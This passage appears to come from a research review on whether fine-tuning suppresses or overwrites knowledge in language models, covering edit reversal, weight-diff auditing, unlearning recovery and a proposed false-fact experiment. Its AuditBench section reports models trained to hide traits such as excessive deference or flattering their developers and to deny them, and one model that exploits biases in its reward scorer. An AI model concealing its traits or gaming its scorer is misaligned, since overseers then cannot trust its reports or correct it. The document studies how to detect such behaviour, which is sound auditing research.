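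Removing an edit did not always bring back the original answer. Llama 3 originally completed a sentence about the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship with "Canada", and the edit changed this to "Belgium". After the edit was removed, the model answered "the United States". The edit may have destroyed the original answer, or removing it may have damaged that answer. Some successes involved no knowledge of the fact. The edit to Qwen about Bruce Fairbairn concerned his place of death, but the base model completed "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with "the age of", and so did the model with the edit removed.

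Other editing methods were harder to reverse. For single MEMIT edits, the best reversal rates were 55 per cent on Qwen2.5 and 75 per cent on Mistral 7B. AlphaEdit is designed to keep its changes away from directions that existing knowledge depends on, which makes an edit less prominent. Youssef and colleagues had to delete 475 components from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL to reverse 81 per cent of its edits, and 2,162 in Llama 3 to reverse 64 per cent. Many of the base model's answers survived these large deletions, which suggests that they depended mostly on other parts of the network. A low reversal rate does not show that an edit erased the fact, because the edit may lie outside the strongest components.

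Deleting whole components also removes edits that a developer wants to keep. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 edits to a model and tried to reverse some of them while leaving the others in place. They used gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that shrink individual entries within the strongest components. They trained the gates to reproduce the answers that the edited model gave once its strongest components were deleted, so the original answers still came from the edited model and the base model wasn't used as a target.

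The researchers reversed 50 of 100 ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. On reworded questions about those 50 facts, agreement with the base model rose from 21 to 96 per cent. On the other 50 facts, the resulting model still agreed with the edited model 74 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent when the researchers deleted the strongest components entirely. The method worked less well for MEMIT edits to Llama 3, where the corresponding figures were 59 and 55 per cent.

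As a comparison, the researchers used AlphaEdit to write the same target answers back into the model. On GPT-2 XL, this gave 85 per cent agreement on both sets of facts. Counting returned answers therefore does not distinguish an answer that someone has written back in from one that was there all along.

### Hidden behaviours in ordinary fine-tuning

Selective removal has also uncovered behaviour, though not a false fact, in models made by ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models for testing methods of finding hidden behaviour. Each model has one of 14 traits, such as deferring too readily to users or opposing AI regulation, and was further trained not to admit it. Some models learned their trait from documents describing it, and others from chat transcripts demonstrating it.

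The method in *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* keeps only the strongest component of each matrix in the adapter. Its developers had noticed that most of these matrices have a stable rank between 1 and 2. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. For example, singular values of 10, 3 and 1 give a stable rank of 110/100, or 1.1, which means one direction dominates. The developers guessed that the strongest component holds the trait and the weaker ones hold the training to deny it.

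Each reduced model answered 15 questions, and GPT-5 read the replies and listed ten possible traits. The list included the correct trait for 85 to 98 per cent of the document-trained models, but for only 18 to 38 per cent of the transcript-trained models. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With the full adapter, the only fault it reported was hedging too much, but with the reduced adapter, it reported that it might be too agreeable with users who had certain professional affiliations.

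These models are a useful test case because we know they learned a trait first and then learned to deny it. The base model never had the trait, so an accurate confession must depend on what remains of the adapter. An original answer such as "Paris" could instead come from the base model, because removing a component from an adapter restores the base model along that direction.

The developers say they haven't confirmed their explanation. Discarding the weaker components also makes the adapter's total change smaller, so to test the explanation they would need to compare the result with shrinking the whole adapter evenly. The results for transcript-trained models may be poor simply because there was little to uncover. Before the training to deny their traits, these models confessed only 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for document-trained models.

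A single direction also seems to work only for models with a single trait. The developers tried the method on a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. They identified none of the biases when they used one direction per matrix, and three of the biases when they used two or three directions.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a conference paper on the same method, concludes that the behavioural changes from fine-tuning are concentrated in a few directions, but this is not true of all fine-tuning. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two models trained by reinforcement learning to write code and found that the ten strongest directions explained only 10 to 19 per cent of the difference in each layer. The effect on behaviour was instead concentrated in the middle layers. When the researchers exchanged layers between the models,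 eight middle layers accounted for about half of the effect, while the first and last quarters of the network had little effect.

The strongest directions of a weight change can also reveal what a model has been trained to forget. Zhong and Raghunathan, in *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, checked how closely a model's activations lined up with these directions. In three models that had undergone unlearning, this method detected requests about the forgotten material with 36 to 95 per cent accuracy, while flagging about 2 per cent of ordinary requests. The models evidently still responded distinctively to the topic, but a model can recognise a topic without retaining the facts about it.

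For false facts, the closest work studies activations instead of weights. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) examined ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including some trained on synthetic documents about false facts, and isolated directions in their activations that caused the new behaviour. Researchers could block such a direction and test the model on held-out false facts, though this would not restore any base weights.

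### Restoring a model's admissions of ignorance

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model stop admitting that it does not know something. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and the model began to invent answers to questions that have none. They call the lost ability honesty, and they argue that the model could still recognise such questions but had become worse at saying that it could not answer them.

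Their repair restores selected neurons to their values before fine-tuning. They chose neurons that mattered for admitting ignorance but not for the new task, in the layers where fine-tuning had changed those neurons most. They then adjusted the restored neurons so that each layer's outputs came closer to the base model's. Although the method is selective, it still changes 20 per cent of the model's parameters.

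The researchers scored the models on five tests with F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. They also tried choosing the neurons at random and leaving out the adjustment.

| Version of the model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 52.0 |
| Random neurons restored, no adjustment | 54.2 |
| Random neurons restored, with adjustment | 65.4 |
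| Selected neurons restored, no adjustment | 66.0 |
| Selected neurons restored, with adjustment | 72.8 |

Accuracy on the new task fell only slightly, from 30.7 to 30.3 per cent. The choice of neurons helped, but restoring random neurons with the adjustment produced about two thirds of the full gain, which makes it hard to argue that a particular set of neurons controls honesty. Some of the gain may also come from the model refusing more often in general. On one test, F1 rose from 56.5 to 68.3 while the gap between refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions narrowed from 23.3 to 17.6 percentage points.

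Both the restored values and the adjustment come from the base model, so the repair could work even if fine-tuning had destroyed the ability. Shi and colleagues have better evidence from the fine-tuned model. They trained probes on the base model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and the same probes still worked well on the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning had preserved the distinction in nearly the same form. The probes do not show whether the model used it.

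The researchers also found that the model largely recovered after only 60 steps of training on examples of admitting ignorance. They take this speed as a sign that the ability had survived. To support this, they would need to show that a model without the ability learns more slowly, as Wang and colleagues did for the robot that relearned to open a drawer. Any model may find it easy to learn to reply "I don't know", and a model that gave this reply to every question would also decline all the unanswerable ones.

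## Does a sudden or gradual return reveal suppression?

An answer that returns suddenly when an experimenter undoes part of the fine-tuning seems to have been there all along, while one that returns gradually seems to have been rebuilt. If these impressions are right, moving the weights back in steps could distinguish a model that merely stopped saying "Paris" from one that came to believe "Madrid".

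### The argument from suddenness

No published work appears to state this argument in full. A reconstruction would run as follows:

1. Suppression adds a small override to the model and leaves the old knowledge intact.
2. As the experimenter weakens the override, it fails all at once.
3. Revision rewrites the knowledge itself, which returns by degrees as the old weights come back.
4. So a sudden return means suppression, and a gradual return means revision.

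Even if the first three claims are true, the conclusion follows only if every model has either suppressed the old answer or revised its belief. A model might instead have an override for some tasks and rewritten knowledge for others, and its old answers could then return suddenly or gradually.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) supports the idea that an override can be small. It studies toy networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. Further training makes a network stop reporting one feature but not the others. In some of these networks, restoring a single bias (a constant added to a score) to its earlier value was enough to recover detection of the missing feature. A language model may need a much larger change, because training might have to alter many layers to stop it from producing "Paris" in quizzes, conversations and essays, even if the model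 still relies on Paris when it recommends a language to practise.

The claim that a weakened override fails all at once is harder to defend. The simplest override subtracts a fixed amount from the answer margin. If the base margin is 3 and the override subtracts 5, scaling the override by α gives a margin of 3 − 5α, which changes at a constant rate. The add-on modules in *LARA* are overrides of this kind. As their strength fell from 1 to 0, perplexity moved steadily from the trained model's value to the base model's. But perplexity is averaged over many tokens, so jumps in single answers might not show up in it.

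In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured individual answers under activation steering, which adds a multiple of a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct toward five personas that it rarely adopts, such as a narcissist and a moral nihilist, and asked it whether it would make various statements. On their account, the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona change in proportion to the steering strength, and examples in the prompt add a separate amount. A formula based on this account predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. The model's behaviour still flipped suddenly as the odds passed 1:1.

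An override could also produce a sudden change in the margin itself if it worked through a threshold. Suppose a unit doesn't respond to the override's signal until the signal exceeds half its full strength. The margin would then stay at 3 for every α up to 0.5 and fall to −2 at α = 1, crossing zero at 0.8. Between 0.5 and 1, it would change twice as fast as it would without the threshold, and a sharper threshold would make it change faster still. But thresholds aren't specific to suppression, because a network could just as well use its new knowledge only when the signal carrying it is strong enough.

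The claim that revised knowledge returns gradually assumes that revision requires large changes to the model. Slocum and colleagues' rank-1 adapters, which implanted beliefs strongly after enough training, cast doubt on this. So does *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), which examined LoRA adapters that make a model draw conclusions its training data never stated. The researchers reduced an adapter's effect to a single vector and added it to the original model's activations for every input. In early layers, the vector performed about as well as the adapter on one task, though its results varied more and generalised less well. If adding one vector can change what a model infers, a revised belief can fade in the same way as an override.

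### The opposite prediction

Confidence alone can reverse the argument's verdict. Suppose two models start from the same base model, which prefers "Paris" by a margin of 4. Suppression training leaves the first with a margin of −2, because the old answer still competes with the new one. Revision leaves the second with a margin of −18. If the margins change in a straight line, the results are:

| | Suppression | Revision |
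|---|---|---|
| Margin after fine-tuning | −2 | −18 |
| Return point | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Width of the change from 10 to 90 per cent | 0.73 | 0.20 |

The old answer now returns early and gradually if it was suppressed, and late and suddenly if the model revised its belief. This is at least as plausible as the original argument, because a model that has adopted a new belief may well give its answer more confidently than one that has only learned to avoid the old answer.

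The rival prediction isn't secure either, because it depends on the margin after fine-tuning, which an experimenter can change by training for longer. Long training on instructed-false answers might push the margin to −18 and leave the old belief in place, while short training on documents might change the belief but leave a margin of −2. Even after the belief is revised, the old answer can return earlier than the table suggests if the margin isn't linear in α. With a margin of 4 − 22α², for example, "Paris" returns at α = 0.43 instead of 0.18.

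The closest published sweep doesn't fit either prediction neatly. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) moved models along the straight line from their original weights to weights produced by unlearning. The models behaved much like the originals for much of the line, and strong forgetting began only past a threshold. In the opposite direction, the forgotten material would therefore return early and abruptly. Under the original argument, the abruptness would indicate suppression. The rival prediction doesn't settle the case, because it covers only a return that is both early and gradual.

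One of their measures could also make a steady change look like a threshold. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could have come from the same distribution. Suppose each set has 400 numbers (an invented size) and the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions shrinks steadily from 0.15 to 0.10 to 0.05. The p-value goes from 0.0002 to 0.04 to 0.70, so almost all of the rise on a graph of p-values comes in the second step.

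### Margins, matched confidence and unexpected jumps

A defender of the argument can answer some of these objections. Experimenters can record answer margins instead of top answers, which removes the jumps that the softmax and the ranking create. They can also compare only equally confident models, for example by choosing checkpoints at which an instructed-false model and an immersive-false model have the same margin. However, stopping one training run earlier may also change how far that model's belief has shifted.

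The most useful reply is to look for departures from the expected curve. If the base margin is 4 and the fine-tuned margin is −6, the straight line between them is 4 − 10α. As α falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the margin should rise by 1, from −4 to −3. Confidence cannot explain a rise from −5.5 to +3.5 over the same interval.

Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of prompts and steering add up, which suggests a way to check such a jump. An experimenter could add a hint to the prompt that raises the margin by 1 at both ends of the line. If the answer flips because the margin drifts past zero, the hint should move the return point from 0.4 to 0.5. If it flips because the weights cross a threshold between 0.8 and 0.7, the hint will barely move the return point, because a margin that rises from −4.5 to +4.5 still changes sign in the same place.

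A confirmed jump would show that something in the network switches on or off. It could be an override, a piece of new knowledge or a by-product of the training settings, such as the strong new directions that Xie and Alanwar found in LoRA updates. Before treating jumps as a sign of suppression, researchers would have to show that they are more common in models known to suppress an answer, which nobody appears to have done.

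### Is a half-reverted model still the same model?

A sweep also tests models other than the fine-tuned one, a problem that better measurement cannot fix. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, object that recovering forgotten knowledge by changing a model's weights means "effectively producing a new model". If the model at α = 0.6 says "Paris", this shows only what that model is disposed to say, and the fine-tuned model may have no such disposition.

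Philosophers faced the same problem in defining dispositions such as fragility. On the simplest definition, a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the right way when tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a counterexample from C. B. Martin, in which a dead wire is connected to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would pass every test for being live, but only because the test changes it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, responds that a disposition depends on some property of the thing, called its causal basis. To find out whether a glass is fragile, we should ask whether it would break if someone struck it and it kept that property.

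Moving a model back toward its base weights can have the same effect as Martin's device, because the restored weights may supply knowledge that fine-tuning had destroyed.

Lewis also imagines a glass that is fragile because of one property but, if struck, would instantly exchange it for another that makes it equally fragile. The glass would break, but not because of the property that originally made it fragile. Similarly, a model might have suppressed "Paris" and kept the old knowledge, yet at α = 0.6 produce the answer from the restored weights. It would be correct to conclude that the model had suppressed the answer, but its reply would not be evidence of that.

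Suppression is more like packing material around a glass, which keeps the glass from breaking but doesn't make it less fragile. Philosophers call this a mask. In a model, the mask is part of the object, because fine-tuning has put the override in the weights. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Choi denies that an object can mask its own disposition in this way. Lauren Ashwell argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that it can. Her example is a poisonous berry that is safe to swallow whole because its skin is indigestible. Removing the skin exposes poison that was already there.

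If Choi is right, a model with such an override has no disposition to say "Paris". It may still be disposed to recommend French to a visitor, which the override doesn't mask. An experimenter can therefore look for suppression in the model's inferences without deciding whether the model has a hidden disposition to say "Paris".

The objection still applies to smaller steps, because even at α = 0.99 the experimenter has moved the model in a direction calculated from the base weights.

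### Tests that leave the weights alone

Zhang and colleagues changed only the prompt. They took questions that models had answered correctly before unlearning and removed words one at a time to see which the original model relied on most. They then asked the unlearned model the full question and added an instruction to focus on some of those words. The instruction used only words from the question or simple question words such as "how", so it added no facts about the answer.

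This recovered an average of 51.2 per cent of the forgotten answers about news articles across six unlearning methods, compared with 33.8 per cent for a baseline method. For questions about the Harry Potter books, the figures were 30.7 and 15.3 per cent. The researchers tried many combinations of words for each question, and each attempt gave the model another chance to produce the right answer. The gain over the baseline is therefore more informative than the total.

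In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), researchers made an auxiliary model unlearn one set of facts and recorded how its activations changed. They used this change as a vector to steer a second model, which had unlearned different facts. The steering recovered some of the facts the second model had unlearned. A comparison vector recovered much less, so a general disturbance cannot explain the result. The figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose the steering strength that recovered the most.

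A similar test for the Madrid model would use the vector from models trained on other falsehoods. It would be the activation version of subtracting a task vector learned from held-out facts, but it would leave the Madrid model's weights unchanged.

Changing activations can still put a model into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, and an experimenter combines the horizontal coordinate of a state at the right-hand edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at the top. Each value is normal, but the resulting point is 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. The researchers found that three common intervention methods produced states that departed from natural ones.

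Some departures, even large ones, are harmless because they are in directions that later layers don't respond to. Others activate pathways that the model doesn't ordinarily use, and these can produce exactly the answer the experimenter expected. The size of a departure therefore doesn't determine whether it is harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network nobody knows beforehand which interventions succeed for the right reason.

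Causal interventions can therefore only partly answer the objection. If a prompt, a vector from unrelated facts and a small step toward the base weights all bring back "Paris", it is less likely that they all created the answer by accident.

### Comparing return points across measures

A sweep would be more informative if it tracked several measures and checked whether they return at the same retained fraction. In the invented example below, three Madrid models share a base model. The table gives the margin in favour of Paris at each end of the line, with the return point in brackets. The probe row gives the probe's score for the truth minus its score for the falsehood, in the probe's own units.

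| Measure | Base model | Suppression | Revision | In-between belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | +4 | −6 (0.40) | −6 (0.40) | −6 (0.40) |
| Lettered options | +5 | +1 (never lost) | −7.5 (0.40) | −1 (0.83) |
| Which language to practise | +2 | +1.5 (never lost) | −3 (0.40) | +1 (never lost) |
| Essay on city tourism | +2 | +1 (never lost) | −3 (0.40) | −3 (0.40) |
| Truthfulness probe | +3 | +2 (never lost) | −4.5 (0.40) | −0.2 (0.94) |

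If every margin changes linearly with α, the three models' direct answers are indistinguishable at every α, but the other measures separate the models. Only the direct answer changed in the suppression model, whereas all the measures changed in the revision model and return together. The in-between model recommends French but writes its essay as if the tower were in Madrid, so its inferences conflict with each other and with its direct answer.

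The results at α = 1 are enough to identify the suppression model without a sweep. A sweep becomes useful when every measure favours Madrid at α = 1 but some return much earlier than others. However, measures can return at different points for reasons unrelated to suppression, such as how strongly the base model favoured each answer. If the revision model's base version had favoured French by 12 instead of 2, the recommendation of French would return at α = 0.80, long before the direct answer, even though fine-tuning had replaced both.

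Cheng and Amiri's sweep is a real example of this ambiguity. As the weights moved toward the unlearned ones, models stopped reproducing the text they were meant to forget before they stopped answering questions about it. Cheng and Amiri conclude that models "first suppress, then unlearn". But a long passage is harder to reproduce than a short answer, as with Pandey's canaries, so a single memory that weakened steadily could produce the same order.

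Psychologists approach this problem with state-trace analysis, a method for judging whether two test scores depend on one underlying quantity or on several. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* warns that finding an effect on one test but not on the other is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that there are several. State-trace analysis instead plots one score against the other under many conditions. As *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains, if the scores depend on only one quantity, all the points must fall on a single line, which may be curved. If they do not, there must be more than one quantity.

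For the Madrid models, an experimenter would plot the margin for the direct answer against the margin for the recommended language. The test requires sweeps from models with different training, because varying α in one model always traces a single line. In the example, the suppression and revision models both have a direct margin of −1 at α = 0.5, but the margin for French is +1.75 in the suppression model and −0.5 in the revision model. Since the same direct margin goes with two different recommendations, no single quantity could determine both the direct answer and the recommendation.

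This comparison would show that training can change assertion and inference separately, regardless of how confident the base model was on each test or the shape of either curve. Because it would not show why, the experimenter must also make sure that one dataset did not simply teach more about languages than the other.

### An experiment on false facts

The data from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, which cover 12 facts, are well suited to an experiment because the instructed-false and immersive-false sets each have a matching set of true answers. Training a model on each of the four sets for every fact, with three random seeds, would take 144 fine-tuning runs. Sweeping from the fine-tuned weights back to the base weights in steps of 0.05 would then give 21 models per run, or 3,024 in all, without further training.

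Before training, the experimenter should remove one group of consequences from every dataset. For the Brexit result, this might be everything about mobile roaming and border checks, including passing mentions in answers to other questions. At each α, the experimenter would then measure:

- the margin between the true and false answers to direct questions
- the probability of each answer among lettered options in rotated order
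- the margin between conclusions about the removed consequences, in conversations that do not mention the fact
- the score from a truthfulness probe trained on unrelated facts

The true-answer models show how far fine-tuning shifts each measure when it teaches nothing false. If a probe also gets worse at separating truth from falsehood in these models, its poorer performance in the false-fact models is not evidence of revised belief.

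A returned answer should also be specific to its question. In *Hidden not Deleted*, one attempted repair ignored the sign of a suppressed score, and the network then made mistakes on inputs that lacked the feature. Similarly, a model has not recovered the Brexit result if it answers "Leave" to every question about a referendum, including the one in 1975, when Britain voted to stay in the European Community.

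Adding random vectors would test whether the direction of the change matters. For each α, the experimenter would leave τ in place and add a random change as large as the part of τ that the sweep removes. For a fair comparison, the random change to each matrix should have the same singular values as the removed part but random directions.

Further training on unrelated material would be a poor substitute for random vectors. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined why small networks recovered an erased concept after such training. The two explanations considered were that small disturbances had undone a shallow erasure, or that training had pushed the weights back toward their old values. The weights consistently moved parallel to the change made by the erasure, so random drift was not a good explanation.

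Random vectors can serve as a control and also provide evidence of suppression. They contain no information about the true answer, so if they bring it back, the fine-tuned model must still have contained it in some form. This works only for questions with many plausible answers. The Brexit vote had two possible outcomes, so anything that weakens "Remain" favours "Leave" by default. A question about who won a large contest would be better, provided the true winner isn't the most famous candidate.

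To test the argument from suddenness, the experimenter would pair instructed-false and immersive-false models whose direct margins are within 0.5 of each other, then compare the largest departure of each model's margin from the straight line. If the type of training made no difference, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of the same type showing the larger departure for at least 10 of the 12 facts.

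| Claim | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A sudden return means suppression | At equal confidence, immersive-false models jump as often as instructed-false ones, or models jump that already reason from the false answer |
| Suppression returns early and gently, revision late and abruptly | The difference disappears at equal confidence |
| Instructed-false training causes suppression | At α = 1, the models reason from the false answer about the removed consequences, and random vectors do not bring back the true one |
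| Immersive-false training causes revision | At α = 1, the models reason from the true answer about the removed consequences, or random vectors bring it back more often than other plausible answers |
| A model has an in-between belief | The split between tasks disappears when the experimenter rewords the questions, repeats the runs or tells the model to answer from first principles |

If random vectors failed to bring back the old answer, that would be weaker evidence than if they succeeded, because random changes may damage the old answer as well as the new one. The inference tests should therefore count most in deciding which models suppress an answer.

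A sudden return would be a useful sign of suppression if, at equal confidence, jumps occurred mainly in models that the inference tests had already identified as suppressing the answer. Researchers could then use jumps to look for suppression in models for which they have no good inference questions. They would first need to find the same pattern in models trained in other ways. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only LoRA on questions and answers, and full fine-tuning or training on documents may produce jumps for different reasons.
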